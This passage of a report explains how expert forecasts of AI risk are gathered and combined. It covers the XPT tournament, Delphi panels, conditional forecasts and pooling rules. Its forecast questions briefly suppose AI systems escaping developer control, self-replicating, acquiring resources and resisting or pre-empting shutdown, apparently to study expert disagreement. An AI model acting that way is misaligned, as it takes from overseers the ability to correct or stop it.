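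The institute could reward accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. For dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what other experts and superforecasters will say and earn more if they are right. This gives people a reason to understand the opposing side. But it rewards them for knowing what others believe, so a participant's own forecast for 2100 could be careless or extreme without reducing their earnings. The institute also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

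At the end of the tournament, AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance. Their median forecasts for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity were 12% and 2.13%, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. The better-known figures of 6% and 1% are for extinction from any cause.

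Both sides had heard serious arguments. Sceptics argued that it would be hard for an AI to kill everyone, including millions of people in remote places whom it would have little reason to pursue, and that people would defend themselves. The more worried participants replied that AI might improve itself until it found a way, might attack first to avoid being switched off, and would only have to succeed once.

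Yet *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of this, "neither side materially moved the other's views". Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. The two groups did agree on some practical matters, even though their estimates of the danger from AI differed eightfold. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks, both gave AI the largest share.

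### Why so few minds changed

Some participants blamed the format. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post, the superforecaster Peter McCluskey complains that the discussion was spread too thinly over the 59 questions. The organisers had asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 each. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, another participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and then waiting over a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded. To this participant, the team felt like a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Anonymity may protect people from pressure, but it also makes it hard to care what the others think or judge how much they know.

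A better format doesn't seem to be enough to produce agreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up on AI risk alone, with 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, they had eight weeks and video calls, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it. The two groups still disagreed widely at the end. This was a hard test because the institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, but it gave them nearly everything the XPT's critics had asked for.

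The choice of participants probably explains much of the original gap. The organisers advertised on a forum for effective altruists, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of superforecasters). One reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. But such openness should also have made them easier to persuade, so it doesn't explain why they didn't change their minds.

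Superforecasters may have had little reason to defer to the experts. McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and felt as well informed about AI risk as the experts. The experts could also doubt the superforecasters, whose record came mostly from questions that resolved within two years. The two groups turned out to be about equally accurate on XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so neither was clearly more credible.

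McCluskey also guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views on how powerful it would become this century. The tournament's closing survey suggests that disagreement about the arrival of AGI was not the main cause. When participants assumed AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The two groups may still have imagined quite different things happening after AGI.

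Karger and colleagues favour a psychological explanation. If nobody will find out who was right for decades, people can look for evidence that supports what they already think without much risk of embarrassment. As evidence, they report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimate suggests that these participants misunderstood their opponents. The pattern of forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it far exceeds human ability should forecast little risk by 2024 and much more by 2100. Both findings also concern only the believers, and the superforecasters were just as hard to persuade.

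The lack of convergence is less puzzling if the two groups began with different opinions. By the rules of probability, an argument that doubles one person's odds of extinction should also double another's if both find it equally strong. Starting from 3% and 0.38%, this gives about 5.8% and 0.76%. Both estimates have risen, but one is still nearly eight times the other. To close the gap, participants would have had to find evidence that only one side lacked, or treat the other side's opinion as evidence. After months of argument, there was probably little such evidence left to find, and neither group respected the other's judgement enough to treat its opinion as evidence.

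Two other explanations are weaker. The first is that nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, but most of the tournament's rewards didn't depend on that. The second is that the tournament took place just before ChatGPT appeared, but according to Astral Codex Ten, the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023 and most stood by their forecasts.

### False agreement, drop-out and the facilitator's hand

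The opposite danger is that a panel agrees too easily. In versions where only outliers have to explain their answers, a busy panelist can avoid writing an explanation by moving a few points towards the median. Organisers can instead ask everyone for reasons, and can share the arguments before revealing any numbers. They should also publish the first-round answers, because a reader who sees only the final range can't tell whether the panelists learned anything or merely conformed.

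Whether a panel reaches consensus also depends on how agreement is defined. For ratings of who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for them, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale. They also required more than 60% to fall exactly on the median according to their main text, but more than 50% according to their supplement. An item that met the 90% requirement with 55% of answers on the median would therefore count as a consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the main text's.

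By their count, 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The rule is harder to meet at the end of the scale, where only two of the five answers lie within a point of the median, so this agreement looks real. For the severity of the risks, Saeri and colleagues sensibly set no consensus threshold and published the distributions. The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were.

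Drop-out can create agreement without anyone changing an answer. Suppose 190 of 272 panelists, or 70%, hold one view, and the 58 who leave all disagree with it. The same 190 people then make up 89% of the 214 who remain. Nothing suggests that the losses from this panel were so one-sided, but the final percentage alone can't rule that out. An organiser can check by comparing the first-round answers of people who left with those of people who stayed, and can count a leaver's last answer in the final result. Shorter questionnaires help reduce drop-out. The organisers of this panel filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, which saves time but probably also encourages people to keep them unchanged.

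A facilitator can influence a panel without meaning to, because panelists see each other's views only through the facilitator's summary. In the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the facilitators grouped the suggested research questions and listed first the topics they thought had interested the panel most. Panelists then rated the questions in that order, and items near the top of a long list may get more careful attention or higher ratings. Shuffling the order for each panelist would remove this effect. Two people could also write summaries independently, and the panelists could check that the summaries included their arguments.

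In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from RAND, where Delphi began, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that structured disagreement is more useful than consensus. They want decision-makers to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values. This matters because more rounds might settle a dispute about which industries are exposed to AI fraud, but are unlikely to settle one about who should pay for it.

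### Language models as facilitators and panelists

Because reading hundreds of comments is slow, organisers have begun to use language models to summarise them. In the panel run by Saeri and colleagues, experts saw AI-written summaries above the original comments. The summary of comments on AI systems that pursue their own goals began with the experts who expected substantial or severe harm, then covered doubts about whether current safeguards would work, and only towards the end included those who thought the whole risk implausible. A human might have chosen the same order, and panelists could read the comments, but many people will read only the summary. Giving half of a panel the comments alone would show whether the summaries shift the estimates.

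*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) redesigns the panel around a language model, mainly for health and related fields. It argues that existing methods lose the conditions experts attach to their advice, define consensus inconsistently, and don't show how organisers drew their conclusions from the comments. The model helps to bring the material together, a small group of senior experts interprets it, and a human facilitator stays in charge. The tests compared the model's conclusions with those of human experts. This is a reasonable way to check a summariser, but a forecaster that agrees with experts will also repeat their mistakes.

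Other researchers have used AI models as panelists. In 2025 the non-profit SaferAI estimated how AI changes the risk of cyberattacks, using both a Delphi study with human experts and a set of simulated experts. Simulated experts cost almost nothing and never drop out. But ten copies of one model share the same training, so their agreement is little more informative than a single answer. The training data probably also included the published surveys, so a simulated panel that dates HLMI to 2047 may be repeating the ESPAI result.

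The best way to check forecasts is against real events. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) gave twelve language models 31 yes-or-no questions from a three-month forecasting tournament. The models' median forecasts were about as accurate as those of 925 human forecasters. In a second experiment, the researchers showed two of the models the human median and let them revise their forecasts, much as a Delphi panelist would. Their accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better still. The models are now out of date, and newer ones may make better use of the human median. The questions also resolved within months, so the experiment can't show how well a panel of models, or of people, would forecast AI decades ahead.

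## Conditional forecasts and the search for what divides experts

Months of argument in the XPT produced little agreement, and a final probability doesn't show the reasons behind it. Two people may both think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, one because they don't expect AI to become powerful soon and the other because they expect people to keep powerful AI under control. Organisers can separate such reasons with conditional forecasts, in which a person gives the probability of one event assuming that another happens. Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's forecast of something else.

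### The coherence test

Let *U* be the event of ultimate interest and *C* the condition. P(U|C) means the probability of U given that C happens. Since U must happen either with C or without it,

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C).

Suppose an expert puts the chance that AI will cause a disaster by 2050 at 20%, and the chance that some AI system will escape its developers' control by 2030 at 30%. If one did escape, the expert would raise the chance of disaster to 40%. Disasters that follow an escape then account for 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 of the total 0.20. The other 0.08 comes from the 70% of cases without an escape, so the chance of disaster in those cases, P(U|not C), is 0.08 / 0.70, or about 0.114. Any other figure would be inconsistent with the expert's earlier answers.

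The same rule limits how far people can expect their own forecasts to move. The expert has a 30% chance of moving up to 40% and a 70% chance of moving down to 11.4%, which averages out at the present 20%. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance therefore can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will one day put it at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already contributes 0.1% to the average.

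### How much an answer would teach

Value of information measures how much a person would learn about U, on average, from finding out whether C happened. One way to calculate it uses variance, the average squared distance between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecast of 0.20, the variance is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. The variance of the expert's updated probability is

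0.30 × (0.40 − 0.20)² + 0.70 × (0.114 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.017.

Finding out whether C is true would thus remove about 11% of the expert's uncertainty about U. A more alarming condition can be less informative if it is unlikely. Finding out whether an event with a 1% chance happens would remove only about 3% of the uncertainty, even if the event would raise the forecast to 90%.

Variance almost ignores changes in small probabilities. A move from 15% to 18% counts 900 times as much as a move from 0.1% to 0.2%, although the second doubles the risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, therefore use a logarithmic measure. If C happens, the amount learned is

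P(U|C) × log[P(U|C) / P(U)] + P(not U|C) × log[P(not U|C) / P(not U)].

They calculate the same quantity for "not C" and average the two, weighted by how likely C is. They then divide this average by what the person would learn from being told whether U happens. In the example this gives 10%, close to the result from variance.

### Conditional trees

A ranking is only useful if its questions are good, and *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tried to get better ones from structured interviews. The interviewer starts with a distant outcome and asks the expert for an earlier event that would greatly change its probability. The expert then looks for the next event that would matter, first supposing that the earlier one has happened and then supposing that it hasn't. The result is a branching diagram with a probability on each branch.

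In the example above, the branch on which an AI escapes has a 40% chance of disaster. The expert might add a second event to that branch, such as governments failing to agree on a response. If that failure has a 50% chance and would raise the risk of disaster to 60%, then the risk if governments did agree must be 20%, to keep the average at 40%. On the branch without an escape, the same failure might barely change the risk. A list of separate questions wouldn't reveal this difference, because none of them covers two events happening together.

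The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023. Its ultimate question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions, and eight superforecasters gave the conditional forecasts used to rank them. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, but the platforms hadn't chosen their questions to help predict extinction. The ranking also depends on what eight people expected to learn, and nobody knows yet whether they were right. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) later opened the ultimate question and the four most informative indicators to the public.

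Trees are also useful for comparing two people's reasoning. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that a forecaster take someone else's breakdown of a problem and fill in their own probabilities. If the two people then agree on every branch except one, they know which branch to discuss. The method would work equally well for other disputes, such as whether general intelligence needs a brain-like design.

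### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes in the follow-up to the XPT, with 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The project ran in April and May 2023. The median worried participant spent 31 hours on it, less than half as long as the median sceptic.

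The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. This small convergence came partly from outside events. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three gave policy responses to AI as the reason.

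Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, then chose four for forecasts of about an hour. All but one would resolve by 2030. Participants gave the probability of each event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened, and the organisers calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't.

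The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a worried participant and a sceptic, this question was expected to narrow the gap more than any other. The table gives the forecasts of the pair for whom its effect was typical, a worried participant and a sceptic given the aliases Yael and Blake.

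| | Yael | Blake | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| Chance if METR finds these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| Chance if it doesn't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |
| Chance that METR finds them | 31.5% | 15% | |

Rosenberg and colleagues put the chance that METR finds these abilities at 22%, a compromise figure. Weighting the two possible gaps by this probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. They report 21.5 points, a reduction of about 5%. The small difference is probably because they converted their figure from a logarithmic measure.

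Even that 5% depends on whose forecast of the finding is right. Using Yael's 31.5% chance of a finding, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because nobody can expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction. Using Blake's, it shrinks by almost two points. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does, and most of the change would come from Yael becoming less worried if METR found nothing. If METR did find these abilities, the gap would grow.

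The two groups rarely had the same cruxes. For the worried group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. The median sceptic wouldn't have changed their forecast in response, so learning the answer would on average widen the gap between the groups. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. Each group apparently trusted people like themselves to recognise good evidence.

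Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from finding out whether US economic growth averages at least 4% from 2023 to 2030, or whether the government requires testing of AI systems before release. Even when participants could each choose their own best question, that question had only 5% of the maximum value for the median worried participant and 10% for the median sceptic.

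One reason is that a question resolving in 2030 leaves seventy years of the forecast period still to come. The groups also disagreed more about when AI would do great harm than about whether it would. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being. But when asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Several cruxes together might have explained more of the gap, but the organisers didn't ask for forecasts that assumed more than one event at a time.

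Scholars in other fields have had more success with adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of surveyed participants reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. But rival scientists can run a study together and see the result, which the people arguing about 2100 could not do.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about its effects?

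Similarly, someone who expects modest economic growth may doubt that AI will improve quickly, or may think that even excellent AI would take decades to change the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, tried to measure how much each kind of disagreement matters. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it.

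Respondents first forecast the economy without assuming anything about AI. They then forecast it again under three scenarios, similar to LEAP's, in which AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The average economist gave this scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%.

The table gives median forecasts for the middle of the century. Growth is the annual average for 2045 to 2049. Labour force participation is the share of adults working or looking for work. The forecasts are for the start of 2050, and the share was 62.6% in early 2025. The "AI experts" group combines company staff and policy researchers.

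| Group | Growth, no assumption | Growth, rapid progress | Participation, no assumption | Participation, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Even under rapid progress, the economists' median growth forecast was below the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. They explained that new technologies such as electricity took decades to spread, and that shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political trouble could hold growth back. Assuming rapid progress, they also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth by 2050, compared with 75% without that assumption.

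The economists' medians for growth up to 2030 roughly pass the coherence test. They were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. Weighting these by the probability of each scenario gives 2.47%, close to the median forecast of 2.5% made without assuming any scenario.

To separate the kinds of disagreement, Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each economist's forecasts, pooled the curves and divided the total variance into four parts:

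| Source of variance | Growth to 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about outcomes within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

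By this measure, disagreement about the effects of AI contributes roughly fifty times as much to the variance in growth forecasts as disagreement about AI progress. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people mainly disagree about how good AI will become.

The result partly reflects how little these economists expect AI to matter for growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Since rapid progress adds only about 0.8 percentage points to the median growth forecast for 2030, increasing its probability from 6.7% to 20% would raise expected growth by about 0.1 points. Their growth forecasts under rapid progress differed by more than that, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%. If everyone in the sample expected rapid progress to bring 20% growth, the same difference in probability would shift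 expected growth by more than two points. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the people with the most extreme expectations.

The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Respondents gave full ranges only for rapid progress and for the forecast without assumptions, so the analysis merges the slow and moderate scenarios. But economists disagreed most about how likely slow progress is, with the middle half giving it a probability between 17% and 60%. A rough calculation from the medians suggests that separating the two scenarios would shift less than two of the 16.1 percentage points to disagreement about AI, so the conclusion would hold. Respondents may also have interpreted "rapid progress" differently. Their written comments suggest that those who departed from the description mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive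 work and slower progress in robotics.

The finding therefore seems sound for economists, but it doesn't settle what divides them from people who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years.

### Risk under slow and rapid progress

LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, used slow and rapid scenarios to ask about catastrophe, meaning the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's forecasts for a catastrophe related to AI:

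| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about 12 for 2030 and by five for the later dates. The median expert attributed two-thirds of catastrophic risk this century to AI under rapid progress, and about 30% under slow progress. Forecasters who disagreed about the size of the risk still agreed that faster progress increases it by leaving society less time to adapt.

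The scenarios made less difference to forecasts of cybercrime. The median expert forecast that losses reported to the FBI would reach $46 billion in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress, up from almost $21 billion in 2025. Under rapid progress, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040. With no assumption about AI, they expected the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay at about two.

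Experts thought smaller disasters were likely even without assuming rapid progress. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

### Mistaking a condition for a cause

A world with rapid AI progress may differ from one with slow progress in other ways that affect the risk of catastrophe, so the LEAP forecasts don't imply that slowing AI down would cut that risk by four-fifths.

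Suppose there is a 20% chance of an arms race between major powers. AI progress has a 50% chance of being rapid if there is an arms race and a 10% chance if there isn't. Suppose also that catastrophe has a 20% chance if there is an arms race and a 2% chance if there isn't, whether or not AI progress is rapid.

The overall probability of rapid progress is then 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 18%. An arms race accounts for 10 of those 18 percentage points, so someone who learns that progress is rapid should put the chance of an arms race at 56%. The chance of catastrophe given rapid progress is 0.56 × 20% + 0.44 × 2%, or about 12%. Without rapid progress, the chance of an arms race is 12% and the chance of catastrophe is about 4%. Catastrophe is almost three times as likely when progress is rapid, but slowing AI down would not make it less likely, because the arms race raises the chance of both.

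Rapid progress probably adds to the risk, and LEAP's forecasters described ways it could. But the fivefold difference combines that effect with everything else forecasters associate with rapid progress, so the Forecasting Research Institute says the scenarios only "partially identify" the added risk.

The adversarial collaboration had the same ambiguity. A participant who learns that the government has regulated AI may become more worried, reasoning that only an alarming event would have persuaded it to act. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants answered this way, treating the condition as a clue to what else had happened. Such answers help people decide what to believe once the news arrives, but not which policies to support.

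Organisers who want to know what effect a policy would have need to ask about that effect directly. Karger and colleagues asked about six policies and told respondents to consider each policy's effect in isolation, ignoring the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. This wording makes it clear that the question is about the policy's effect, although respondents can still be wrong about it. The median economist thought that retraining support for displaced workers would raise labour force participation by half a percentage point by 2030.

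### Answers that contradict each other

Some sets of answers can't all be true. If the expert in the first example had given an AI escape a 60% chance instead of 30%, the probability of an escape followed by a disaster would be 0.60 × 0.40 = 24%. That is more than the 20% the expert gave for all disasters, so the probability of a disaster if no AI escaped would have to be −10%.

Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 conditional forecasts, about 2% of the total, because they were incoherent. The true share may be higher, because participants never stated the probability of catastrophe if the event *didn't* happen. If a participant's other answers implied 11.4% for this probability but they would have said 20%, the contradiction would have gone unnoticed. Asking for this probability too would reveal more contradictions but make the survey longer.

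Karger and colleagues found more problems when they asked for ranges. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of the distributions they fitted to economists' answers were incoherent. For example, an economist might be very unsure about growth under rapid progress, consider rapid progress fairly likely, and yet give a narrow range for growth overall. The uncertainty left for the other scenarios would then have to be negative, which is impossible. Some of these failures may come from the choice of curve rather than the economists' beliefs. Excluding these economists avoids impossible numbers, but the results then describe only those whose answers were coherent. It is better to show respondents the contradiction while they can still fix it. Karger and colleagues did this for simpler inconsistencies, and the corrections changed the group's forecasts only slightly.

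The coherence test applies to one person at a time. A group's medians can fail it even if every member passes, because the median answer to each question may come from a different person.

### Conditions that are hard to imagine or never happen

A condition such as "an AI resists being shut down" covers everything from a harmless software fault to an AI fighting off a government. If a sceptic imagines the software fault and someone who already fears AI imagines the fight, they will seem to disagree about what the event would mean, even if they would react identically to the same event.

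Rosenberg and colleagues found that such answers can be unstable. They asked participants to suppose that AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In ten-minute forecasts, the worried group's median chance of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, below the 25% they had started with. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some participants may have thought that the deaths would prompt governments to act, and others that they would be the start of something worse.

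Precise rules help, but they can make the condition differ from what people have in mind. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released. Anyone asked to assume no such restriction by 2030 would therefore have to include worlds where the suspension happened, which few people would think to do.

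Even a clear condition may never be met, and then nobody can score the forecast. *Metaculus introduces new conditional pair forecast questions* describes paired questions, such as whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, would decline if Bing had at least 5% of the search market in March 2024, and whether it would decline if Bing had less. Only one of the two can be scored. With LEAP's three scenarios, at least two-thirds of the conditional forecasts will go untested.

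The untested forecasts are often the most interesting. The median sceptic gave the two deadly AI events a 0.25% chance, so an organiser would need about 400 equally unlikely conditions to expect one to come true. Forecasters also have little incentive to think hard about a forecast that will probably never count towards their score. Rosenberg and colleagues found little evidence on whether people are calibrated when they make such conditional forecasts. Organisers could collect some by asking many questions about the next few months, using conditions that have a reasonable chance of happening. They could then check the forecasts whose conditions were met.

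## How many answers become one forecast

If three experts give an event chances of 2%, 10% and 60%, the group's forecast can be 10%, 13% or 24%, depending on which common rule the organiser uses to combine them. In surveys about dates, the organiser must first turn each person's few answers into a curve.

### From three answers to a curve

Among the ESPAI respondents who named years for HLMI in 2023, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Suppose one respondent gave these three answers. The software fits a gamma distribution to them by adjusting its shape and scale to minimise the squared differences between the distribution's probabilities and the respondent's. A shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fit very well, giving 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53.

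Now suppose a colleague who was asked for probabilities gave HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. Grace and colleagues average the fitted curves year by year. For these two curves, the average is about 40% at 20 years and about 65% at 40 years, when the first curve has reached 81%. It crosses 50% after roughly 26 years. In the 2023 ESPAI, the average of all respondents' curves crossed 50% after 24 years.

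The procedure works less well for people who doubt that the event will ever happen. Someone might answer 20 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and "never" for 90%. Grace and colleagues enter "never" as 100,000,000 years. The best-fitting curve passes through the other two points, reaches 90% after about 290 years and is practically at 100% long before year 100,000,000, so it no longer reflects the respondent's doubt. Grace and colleagues report that the size of the number they substitute for "never" made no difference to their results, as this example suggests, since any enormous number gives the same curve.

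Answers of 0% cause a different problem. At least 15% of the people who named probabilities gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years. Any curve that stays flat for 50 years fits such an answer, whether it starts to rise in year 80 or year 8,000, so the fitted date is weak evidence of what the respondent thinks. An organiser can avoid both problems by asking separately how likely the event is to happen at all. LEAP's questions about AGI come close to doing this.

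### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Averaging the experts' curves year by year means averaging probabilities. An organiser could instead average the dates at which the curves reach a given probability, but this can produce a forecast that nobody believes. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a milestone will come between 2028 and 2032, and another is 90% sure that it will come between 2058 and 2062. Averaging their dates gives a 90% interval of 2043 to 2047, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities puts about half the probability around 2030 and half around 2060.

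Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that averaging the values experts give for a fixed probability, such as a date, performs badly. In 18 of 33 studies on subjects such as food safety and ice sheets, the resulting intervals missed the truth so often that a statistical test rejected them at the 5% level. A few answers of "never" would also dominate an average of AI dates. The median avoids this second problem, and Adamczewski notes that it gives the same curve whether the organiser takes it across dates or across probabilities.

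### Mean, median or odds

The geometric mean of odds is a third way to pool probabilities. The organiser converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n experts and converts the result back to a probability. For 2%, 10% and 60%, the odds are 0.020, 0.111 and 1.5. The cube root of their product is 0.150, which is a probability of 13%. The table shows how the result of each of the three rules changes when one expert gives a different answer.

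| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 60% | 24% | 10% | 13% |
| 0.02%, 10%, 60% | 23% | 10% | 3% |
| 0%, 10%, 60% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| 2%, 10%, 90% | 34% | 10% | 21% |

The mean is right if one of the experts is right and nobody can tell which, as the forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues. If each of the three is equally likely to be the reliable one, the chance of the event is a third of 2% plus a third of 10% plus a third of 60%, or 24%. The mean also suits decisions that depend on expected losses. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion, so it is worth buying if the loss is more than 2% likely. One expert puts that chance at 0.1% and another at 10%. The mean is about 5%, which favours the precaution, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, which doesn't. If the two experts are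 equally likely to be right, the expected loss is about $5 billion, so buying the precaution is sensible.

Taking the mean also keeps the total probability at 100%. In an example from the same post, exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and three experts each give a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. The mean gives each outcome a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A commenter suggested rescaling the numbers to total 100%, but then the forecast for one outcome would depend on whether the organiser had also asked about the others.

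A single high answer can dominate the mean. Another commenter imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket well worth buying. Estimates of extinction risk have the same pattern. If nine experts say 0.01% and one says 50%, the mean is about 5%, and it would barely change if the nine had said one in a billion.

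The geometric mean of odds gives such small numbers a lot of weight, which makes sense if people give extreme answers only when they have strong evidence. One of the post's critics simulated experts who follow the same stream of news but stop at different times. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts. Averaging the experts' log odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of their odds, did better than averaging their probabilities. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared pooling rules on real forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than either the mean or the median.

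In AI surveys, though, an extreme answer is often a sign of haste. A respondent who is 100% sure that machines could replace retail salespeople within 50 years probably doesn't have evidence that strong. A single 0% also makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are. Adamczewski found that nearly every year had fitted curves at practically 0% or 100%, so the method was unusable without first capping the extremes. The result then depends largely on the cap chosen. If every probability below 10% is raised to 10% and every one above 90% is lowered to 90%, the geometric mean roughly matches the ordinary mean of ESPAI's answers. Adamczewski considers that a drastic cap for a survey in which respondents are asked for the dates they would give 10% and 90% probabilities.

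The median is the safest choice when some answers are probably careless, because no single person can move it far. However, it ignores how strongly a minority disagrees. It can also jump when opinion splits into two camps. If 51 people say 2% and 49 say 95%, the median is 2%. If two people switch from 2% to 95%, the median becomes 95%, while the mean rises only from 48% to 49%.

### Pushing the pooled answer away from 50%

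Extremizing means moving a pooled forecast further from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than one. If the power is two, a pooled forecast of 80% (odds of 4) becomes 94% (odds of 16), and one of 13% becomes 2%.

The justification for extremizing is that experts may each hold different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, find independent evidence against an event and both arrive at 25%. Each piece of evidence cuts the odds to a third, so together they should cut the odds to a ninth. That gives a probability of 10%, although neither person went below 25%. Satopää and colleagues got their best results by extremizing the combined forecasts of people who were individually too cautious.

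But the correct direction to move the combined forecast depends on where the experts started. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that if two experts both started at 10% and each found evidence that raised their forecast to 25%, the combined forecast should be 50%. Extremizing would lower it below 25%.

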